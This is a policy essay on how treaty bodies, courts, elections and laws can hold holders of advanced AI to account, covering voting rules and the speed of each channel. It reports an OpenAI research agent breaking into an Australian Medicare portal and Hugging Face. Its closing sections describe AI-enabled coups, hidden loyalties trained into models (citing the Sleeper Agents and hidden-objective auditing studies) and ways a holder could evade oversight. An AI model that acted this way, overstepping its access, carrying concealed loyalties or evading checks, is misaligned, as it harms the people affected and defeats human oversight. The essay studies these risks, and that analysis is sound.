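Intelsat, the satellite project that Forethought took as its model, had a treaty, consensus rules and a veto. From 1964 its members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The United States probably accepted the cap partly because a satellite network is worth little without other countries to connect to, but an AI project needs foreign partners much less.

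Under Forethought's plan, America would hold a majority of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. The most serious decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so America alone, or any four of the nine founders, could block them. This is decent protection against a new misuse of the AI, but it would not help the other members punish America for a past one, because America could vote down the penalty.

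People outside the member governments would have less power still, because national courts usually cannot hear cases against international organisations. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. American courts dismissed the victims' lawsuit because of the UN's immunity. The UN apologised in 2016 but never accepted legal liability. Anyone harmed by an international AI project would be in the same position unless its founders created a court that outsiders could use.

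### What the voting rules allow

Under majority voting, a proposal passes when more members vote for it than against it, though some bodies require a two-thirds majority. Under a consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no member objects, so any member can block it. A member who doesn't support a proposal can still let it pass by staying silent.

A veto gives that blocking power to selected members. In the Security Council, a decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself and any amendment to the UN Charter that would take the veto away.

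Consensus is hard to reach in a large group even when nearly everyone agrees. The UN has 193 member states. If each has a 99% chance of accepting a text, and each decides independently, the chance that all accept is:

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14, or 14%

Under a consensus rule, each state would need to be about 99.6% likely to accept the text for it to have an even chance of passing. Under majority voting, a text that each state was 60% likely to accept would pass more than 99% of the time.

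States follow allies and regional groups rather than deciding independently. If the 193 acted as ten independent blocs, each 99% likely to accept a text, the chance of consensus would be about 90%. But objections also tend to come from the states that a text would restrain. If 192 states were certain to accept a text and the one it accused had a 5% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus would be 5%.

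Bargaining also changes the odds of agreement. Negotiators delete whatever a state objects to, which makes agreement more likely and the text weaker. Governments dislike being blamed for a failure, so some give way at the end. However, a government that knows everyone needs its consent can demand more in return. The 14% figure is therefore a poor forecast of how often talks succeed, but it shows that even a little opposition can stop them.

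### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once a system of international control was working. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect for secret ones. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

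The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. It had some reason to keep the veto, since America could count on most of the votes in the UN of 1946. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet cooperation, and the Soviet Union vetoed the plan in the Security Council in June 1948. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

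The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto, because Stalin had already ordered a bomb and the plan would have opened his country to foreign inspectors while America still had its monopoly. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee whose report Baruch adapted, thought the clause on punishment added nothing except a reason for the Soviets to refuse. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules. States would face the same choice under an AI treaty without a veto if the holder of a decisive capability ignored them.

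### The biological weapons protocol

A 1972 convention bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare their most important laboratories, accept visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages.

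On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention and said no redrafting would help. It argued that inspection visits would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed. In December the United States also tried to end the group's mandate, and the convention's members suspended their review conference for a year.

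America's technical objection had some merit, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. AI inspectors would have a similar problem. The same chips can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, and AI companies guard their models at least as closely as drug companies guard their research. But the consensus rule kept the other members from finding out whether imperfect inspections were better than none.

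### Nuclear treaty reviews

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Its 191 parties hold a review conference about every five years, where the other states can ask those five what they have done to disarm. The parties adopt the conference's conclusions by consensus, which they last reached in 2010 and have failed to reach at the three conferences since.

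Each failure involved a dispute about one region. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) recounts that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Russia objected in 2022 to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which it had occupied in Ukraine. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

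The negotiators had already made large concessions, cutting the draft from 13 pages to eight in four weeks. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of states expanding their arsenals and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific commitments of their own.

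They also escaped closer questioning. Early drafts would have made them present reports on their conduct and discuss them with the other states in every review cycle. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, describes how this requirement shrank to a "private plenary" in the next cycle only. On the last day America proposed adopting the changes to the review process separately, but Russia and China objected, so those changes also failed.

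The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have asked delegates to adopt the final draft, which would have made America or Iran object in public. He decided not to, to stay neutral. That is understandable for a chairman, but embarrassment is nearly the only consequence a state faces for blocking consensus. Elbahtimy adds that the text had become so weak that even the treaty's usual supporters hardly cared whether it passed.

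Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should stop focusing on regional issues. That would make agreement easier, but a conference that cannot discuss the states most suspected of breaking the rules is not much use for accountability. The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, and IAEA inspections do not depend on one. The next review is in 2031.

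### Autonomous weapons

Since 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who also work by consensus, have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reported that in December 2021 they agreed only to keep talking.

By 2026 most states clearly wanted more action on AI weapons. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in 2027 and fifteen in 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that within a week 163 countries had voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons.

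The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. The table shows what happened to that proposal, according to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | What the states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
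| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. Løvold plainly sympathises with the majority, but other accounts agree on the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as America and Russia. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Either America or Russia can still block binding rules at a later CCW meeting.

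The General Assembly votes by majority, so one or two states cannot block a resolution. In 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on AI in the command of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. But these resolutions are not binding, which is partly why states tolerate majority voting there.

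### A majority vote on Iran

The IAEA's board is unusual because it decides by majority and its decisions have consequences. The agency's Statute (reprinted in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974) gives each board member one vote. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. The 35-member board used majority voting against Iran four times in fifteen months.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
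|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Iran is breaking its nuclear obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Iran must comply fully with inspections | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Iran must declare its enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | The agency reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The figures come, in order, from UN Geneva (2025), Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Three states voted against each of the four resolutions, so all of them would have failed under a consensus rule.

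Majority voting let the board pass judgment on Iran but gave it no way to make Iran comply. Inspectors have not returned to the sites that Israel and America bombed in June 2025. Iran responded to the November resolution by cancelling an arrangement for resuming inspections there, and by the following June it still had not accounted for its uranium. Its ambassador called the September resolution a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The matter is now before the Security Council, where Russia and China, which both voted against the report, have vetoes.

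A judgment can also help a state that wants to use force. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and Iranian officials accused the agency of providing a pretext for the attack.

Majority voting makes it very important who sits on the IAEA's board. A history of the board's seats by the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) covers decades of argument, including a round of "consultations without end". In 1999 the members approved an amendment to enlarge the board to 43, but the IAEA says it has still not taken effect. An amendment binds every member once two-thirds of them have ratified it (Gesetzblatt der DDR), so the number of ratifications needed keeps rising as new members join. States that founded an AI agency should expect their first division of seats to last a long time.

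### North Korea's withdrawal

A state that dislikes a treaty body's judgment can often leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it doesn't need their approval.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked to see two more sites. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. On 10 January 2003 it revived the 1993 notice and said it had to wait only the one remaining day.

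The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003 by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions. China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed no broad ones until October 2006. By then North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb, and sanctions could not undo the progress it had made.

An AI treaty could discourage states from leaving by requiring a departing state to return chips it obtained as a member and keep accepting inspections of anything it built with them. Lawyers have suggested similar terms for nuclear equipment. Such terms would help against a state that still needed foreign chips, but not much against one whose AI had already made it confident that it could survive alone.

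### What consensus protects

Consensus rules and vetoes have kept powerful states inside institutions they might otherwise have left. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, lost Japan, Germany and Italy, and the United States never joined. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which hold vetoes, has left the UN. At the UN's founding conference in 1945, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a draft of the Charter in front of delegates to show them that rejecting the veto would mean having no Charter. The five had other reasons to stay, but they seem very unlikely to have accepted binding orders from a majority.

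Consensus also protects states that would be outvoted. The 97 least populous members make up a majority of the General Assembly but contain well under a tenth of the world's people. If they could write binding law, they could impose costs on billions of others. Governments are also more likely to obey a rule they accepted.

States can get around a consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, but the major powers may not join. After CCW talks produced only weak limits on landmines, a group of governments negotiated a full ban outside the CCW in 1997, and more than 160 states joined. America, Russia and China never did, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left because they fear Russia. In 2021 Amnesty International UK compared the talks on autonomous weapons to the situation that led to the landmine ban, and campaigners have considered the same solution. If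 the leading AI states stayed out of a ban on dangerous AI, it would mostly bind the countries least able to develop such AI.

### Rules between consensus and majority

| Rule | Example | How it works | Who can still block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | International Monetary Fund | Votes largely follow financial shares, and the biggest decisions need 85% | The United States, with about 16.5% |
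| Double majority | European Union | Most laws need 55% of governments, representing 65% of the population | Four or more governments with over 35% of the population |
| Majorities in two groups | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Two-thirds of parties can tighten existing limits for everyone, if most developing and most developed countries agree | Either group |
| Reversed default | Chemical Weapons Convention | A surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours | 31 council members |

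Weighted votes need an agreed measure of importance, and each obvious measure for AI favours particular states. Votes based on computing power would give the most say to the states that most need supervision, while votes based on population would favour India and China. A double majority would reduce the problem, because neither the AI powers nor the other states could act without the other group's support. The Montreal Protocol's members have almost always agreed without a vote, and knowing that a vote was possible may have helped.

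Reversing the default looks more useful for inspections, because an accused state cannot vote and would need 31 other governments to block the inspection. Nobody has tested this properly, though, because no state has ever requested a surprise inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

After the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Security Council adopted a procedure that reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so a single veto could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Russia and China then refused to recognise them. The procedure prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions,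 but enforcement still depended on the major powers' cooperation.

### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian uses. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

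The panel assesses and reports on existing research without prescribing policy. Its preliminary report of 1 July covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) highlights a warning in the report that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a risk is clear.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work fairly quickly. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concludes that stopping those agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones. It also raises the possibility that states will have to treat AI safety as part of their common security, rather than leave it to companies alone.

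The panel gives governments better information, but it cannot enter a data centre, penalise anyone or make a company hand over records. Its influence depends on whether governments trust it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues that the panel must balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

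The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July and lasted two days. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups among the participants. They can compare policies and embarrass one another there, but the meeting cannot make binding rules. New co-chairs are preparing the second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to build it around the panel's findings.

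### Proposals for binding inspection

The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, but the treaty has no inspectors and lets governments exempt national security activities. In September 2025 a group of scientists and former leaders launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. It asked for strong enforcement but did not specify who would carry it out.

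Two proposals from researchers go further:

- The 2025 plan for "an IAEA for AI" would create an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. States without certification could not import advanced chips.
- A draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would have America and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Its members would track AI chips and check what those chips were doing.

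Both rely on chips because inspectors can count them and few companies can make them. Inspection would be easier than under the failed biological weapons protocol, since large AI data centres are hard to hide, while a dangerous pathogen can fit in a test tube. But this advantage shrinks as researchers learn to train equally capable models with fewer chips.

Cutting off chips would also be faster than any penalty the Security Council is likely to agree on, because exporting states can do it under their own laws. It would work best against countries that import chips and lack frontier AI of their own. America designs most of the leading chips and has the strongest AI companies, so an agency that wanted to penalise an American holder this way would need America's help.

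## How quickly each channel acts

A government can halt exports of AI chips within days, but members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty will not hold their next review until 2031. An owner of advanced AI can do a great deal before a slow channel acts, so a channel's speed partly determines whether it can still change anything.

### Four kinds of delay

The delay before a channel restrains anyone has four parts:

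- **Discovery** lasts until somebody outside the institution learns what it did.
- **Convening** lasts until the people who can judge it next vote, meet or sit.
- **Decision** is the time they take to reach a verdict.
- **Effect** is the time before the verdict changes what the institution does.

How long discovery takes depends more on how well the institution keeps its secret than on the channel. The American phone-records programme ran for more than eleven years before leaked documents proved its existence. The times in the table therefore start when the facts become public. Where there is no typical figure, the table uses cases from earlier sections.

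| Channel | Convening | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American election | Up to 2 years for the House, 4 for the president | One day | 2 months for Congress, 11 weeks for the president |
| Legislative inquiry (CIA detention) | 15 months | 5 years 9 months | A change in the law within another year |
| Annual shareholder meeting | Up to a year | One day | Soon for directors; perhaps never for advisory proposals |
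| Market reaction | None | Minutes to days | Days to weeks, if the institution needs the money |
| Supplier cut-off | None | Hours to weeks | Minutes to switch off machines; 90 days under SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic |
| Court injunction (Anthropic and the Pentagon) | Days, once somebody sues | 27 days from the blacklisting to the first order | At once, unless a higher court suspends it |
| Nuclear treaty review | About 5 years | 4 weeks | No agreed conclusions since 2010 |

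The detention inquiry was unusually slow. The Church committee finished in fifteen months.

Investors and suppliers can act quickly because each can act alone, but they mostly act to protect their own money. Courts are the best exception because a judge can act within weeks and has to apply a public standard, though someone with a right to sue must first find out what happened.

### How far AI could advance in the meantime

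The evaluator METR tracks AI models' progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow over t months by a factor of:

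2^(t ÷ 3.6)

| Delay | Where it occurs | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | New York's deadline for reporting an AI incident | 2% |
| 27 days | Anthropic's first court order | 19% |
| 1 year | Between annual meetings | 10-fold |
| 2 years | Between elections to the House | 100-fold |
| 4 years | Between presidential elections | 10,000-fold |
| 5 years | Between nuclear treaty reviews | 100,000-fold |

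These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The best public models reached about 27 hours in November, so 100,000-fold growth would take them to tasks that need 1,350 years of full-time human work, which nobody could time a person doing. The result is also sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a doubling time 10% longer would reduce the five-year figure to about 36,000-fold, and one 10% shorter would raise it to about 375,000-fold.

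Increasing an AI system's time horizon by the same multiple can also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Performance on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September at an 80% success rate, while the companies' figures, by Naam's ratios, were roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, a leading developer that has not published comparable data.

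Even a perfect measure of task length would not measure political power. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI holder that wanted to defy a court or an electorate would also need chips, electricity and people or machines that would enforce its orders.

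Legislators, auditors and rival companies can use better models too. If their AI improved as fast as the holder's, a 10,000-fold increase would not by itself widen the gap. The danger is greater when the holder keeps its best system to itself, because the overseers are then less capable as well as slower.

Between two elections or annual meetings, an AI owner may train and use several generations of systems, which voters or shareholders will then have to judge all at once.

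### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A 2026 incident shows which steps take up the time. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get private data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government gave to parliament. Most news reports date the breach to 18 June, the date in America at the time.

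| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of a public inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
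| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which apparently went undetected for up to 54 days. OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in, then waited another 29 days to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating first and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

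Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that disclosure of the breach took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). But his own government took nine days to get the news from an inbox to his office. It then set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it plans an AI safety law for 2027. Even if parliament passed that law on 1 January, it would come more than six months after the breach.

The direct harm seems to have been small, as OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But outsiders could not immediately establish what had happened. On the day of the announcement, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's public account did not support Albanese's claim that the agent had written files to a server. In an email that came out later, OpenAI said the agent had created a small test file there.

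### Laws with short deadlines

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines in days. The table separates the instruments that can stop an action from those that only reveal it.

| Instrument | Date | Main requirement or power | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
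| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large developers report such incidents within 72 hours | No |
| European Union's AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers began 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models, fine their providers and restrict sales | Yes, within the European market |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; first deadlines 31 December | Companies hire auditors and set internal controls | Only if the company chooses to |

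A reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, so it can't shorten the time before that. If New York's 72-hour deadline had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Australia. California's 15-day deadline would have required a report 14 days before the email, but neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

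California's law probably would not have covered the breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even if it had, the reports go to state officials, who keep them confidential, so Australia and the public might not have heard about it.

The penalties differ greatly in size. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The European Commission can fine a provider 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, the higher figure is the 3%, which is about eleven days of revenue.

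The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the strongest in the table, but a ban would probably take months because the Commission would normally gather documents and hear from the company first. The power has two large gaps. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, so it does little about governments that hold AI for those purposes. It also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which may well include the work OpenAI's agent was doing in June.

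The White House accord has precise dates but is voluntary. According to Stan, the six companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, form safety monitoring teams and publish timetables for technical controls. They only aim to hold the January board reviews, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and the accord fits that approach.

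Auditors may also be unable to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That is a fair commercial reason, and some of the evidence might well be dangerous to publish, but legislators and voters still have to take the conclusions on trust.

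### Deterrence by slow channels

Even a slow channel can deter misconduct before it acts. A president who expects an election in three years, or a company that expects an inquiry, has a reason to behave well now. On this view, delay matters much less than certainty, and an election's fixed date is an advantage because nobody can persuade the voters not to hold it.

This is a good argument as long as the AI holder expects to remain within reach. In the first section's example, a $30 billion penalty that arrived five years late was worth $18.6 billion to a company that discounted the future at 10% a year. Suppose the company also sees a 20% chance each year that it will escape the channel for good:

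$18.6 billion × 0.8⁵ ≈ $6.1 billion

The delay now removes four-fifths of the penalty's deterrent effect, even if the abuse is certain to be discovered. A company that expected its AI to put it beyond punishment within two years would ignore the penalty altogether.

The expectation of being held to account also does not stop a holder that misjudges its chances of getting away with abuse. A slow channel can still remove that holder later and reverse an ordinary bad policy, but it cannot recall a model whose weights have spread across the internet or restore elections that the holder has ended.

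Accidents are a separate problem. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided to break into the Medicare portal, so fear of punishment could have helped prevent the break-in only by making the company watch its AI agents more closely.

### Rules agreed in advance

One remedy is to make the decision before the emergency. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020.

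Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each AI laboratory publish how long every new generation of its systems took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to check it. The laboratory would also publish, in advance, the checks it must complete before taking its next major step.

The checking time need not be shorter than the building time. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more worried about "review debt", which accumulates when a laboratory trains or releases a new system before anyone has resolved serious questions about the last one. They want an outside supervisor to measure both times, because a company could start counting the building time late or define a complete review too narrowly. The supervisor could also halt certain actions, such as a very large training run or the release of agents from a closed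 test environment.

A rule that stopped all agent tests after any unexplained internet access might have prevented the Medicare breach, since OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic the month before. But they did not understand its significance until July, so they might not have realised that it triggered the rule. Such a rule is harder to apply than one tied to a stock index, because an AI laboratory has to interpret many ambiguous signals rather than read a single public number.

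Publishing the two times takes little effort, and a laboratory could start next week. But it would mostly improve information, and a review finished on time can still be wrong. A binding stop is more valuable but harder to get, because a laboratory that accepts one alone may fall behind its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops take effect only once an agreed number of laboratories have signed, and they think lasting oversight will need legislation. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but the case for writing down a stopping rule early does not depend on their tools.

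### Calls to slow the pace

The other remedy is to slow AI down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

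Slower AI progress could help the slow channels considerably. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, horizons would grow about 100-fold between presidential elections instead of 10,000-fold. In this simple calculation, halving the pace of progress has the same effect as making every channel twice as fast, and it does not require amending a constitution or rushing an inquiry.

So far the company heads have committed to giving evaluators access, which helps with discovery, but not to a particular pace. None of the evaluators would have the power to stop a training run. The leaders' public agreement still gives legislators and investors a standard to hold them to, but each leader can point to the others as a reason to continue. Amodei accepts that democracies will limit any slowdown to keep their lead over China, and he considers a wider international agreement unlikely. Without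 one, the companies could slow down only as far as their governments thought the lead allowed.

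## How an AI holder could disable the channels

Slower AI progress would give voters, courts and treaty bodies more time to act, but that time would help only if they could still act. An AI holder that expects punishment can try to weaken the people who would impose it.

The deterrence condition suggests three ways for the holder to escape:

- It can prevent discovery by keeping what it did from the people entitled to judge it.
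- It can keep those people from agreeing on a punishment or carrying it out.
- It can make the punishment harmless by no longer needing what others could take away.

Partial success at all three also adds up. In the first section's example, the company's expected loss was $6 billion. If it halved the chance of discovery, the chance of punishment and the penalty, the expected loss would fall to an eighth of that:

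0.2 × 0.25 × $15 billion = $0.75 billion

An outsider who noticed only one of these changes might reasonably think it minor.

The table gives an example for each channel. The examples for elections and courts come from *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016), a study of how governments dismantle democracies.

| Channel | What an institution did | What this reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Ecuador's government changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats | Chance of punishment |
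| Legislative oversight | CIA officers destroyed videotapes of interrogations | Chance of discovery |
| Courts | Turkey removed more than 3,000 judges within six months of a 2014 law | Chance of punishment |
| Shareholder votes | SpaceX gave its founder enough votes to win any ordinary ballot alone | Chance of punishment |
| Investors and suppliers | OpenAI signed contracts with several cloud companies, so each has less power over it | Loss |
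| Customers and staff | Until 2024, OpenAI could take back shares from departing staff who would not promise to avoid criticising it | Chance of discovery |
| Treaty bodies | North Korea expelled its inspectors, then withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chances of discovery and punishment |

Not all of these institutions meant to escape accountability. OpenAI, for instance, needed more computing power than one supplier could provide. It is therefore hard to tell from a single decision whether an AI holder is disabling a channel or just running its business.

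### AI-enabled coups

Disabling a channel usually takes many people's help. Officers had to destroy the CIA's tapes, and Turkish officials had to remove the judges. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) that advanced AI could remove the need for such help, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize control of a state.

Today soldiers, police and officials can refuse an illegal order, stall or warn others. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed whoever was in charge, a head of government could give such an order and nobody would be in a position to refuse it.

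Davidson and colleagues also worry about hidden loyalties. Someone who controls an AI system's training could make it secretly serve them while appearing to serve its users. If the army or the civil service then adopted the system, that person would have agents throughout the government. AI systems that helped to build their successors could pass the loyalty on.

Their third concern is that a few people at an AI company or in a government might have exclusive access to the strongest models for planning, hacking or weapons design. Those who might stop them would have weaker systems and might not know that stronger ones existed.

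The argument assumes that AI matches the best human experts at most of this work. It also assumes that armed forces hand over important jobs to AI before anyone has settled whom the systems should obey, and that the systems do what the plotters want. Exclusive access matters much only if one AI project has a large lead, which could come from AI that rapidly improves AI.

Two papers offer some experimental evidence on hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code normally and flawed code when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the aim, while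 the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. An outside auditor therefore needs much more access than an ordinary customer has.

These were simple behaviours, though. A loyalty that could support a coup would have to work in unforeseen situations, survive later training and go undetected in tests, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build one reliably with today's methods.

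Other objections apply to the argument as a whole. Machines can't yet replace most soldiers and police, and the lead in AI changes hands too often for anyone to have kept exclusive access for long. Plotters would also have to trust AI systems they couldn't fully check, and if those systems had aims of their own, the plotters might hand them control of the state. That risk might deter careful plotters, but it would make an attempt by reckless ones more dangerous for everyone else.

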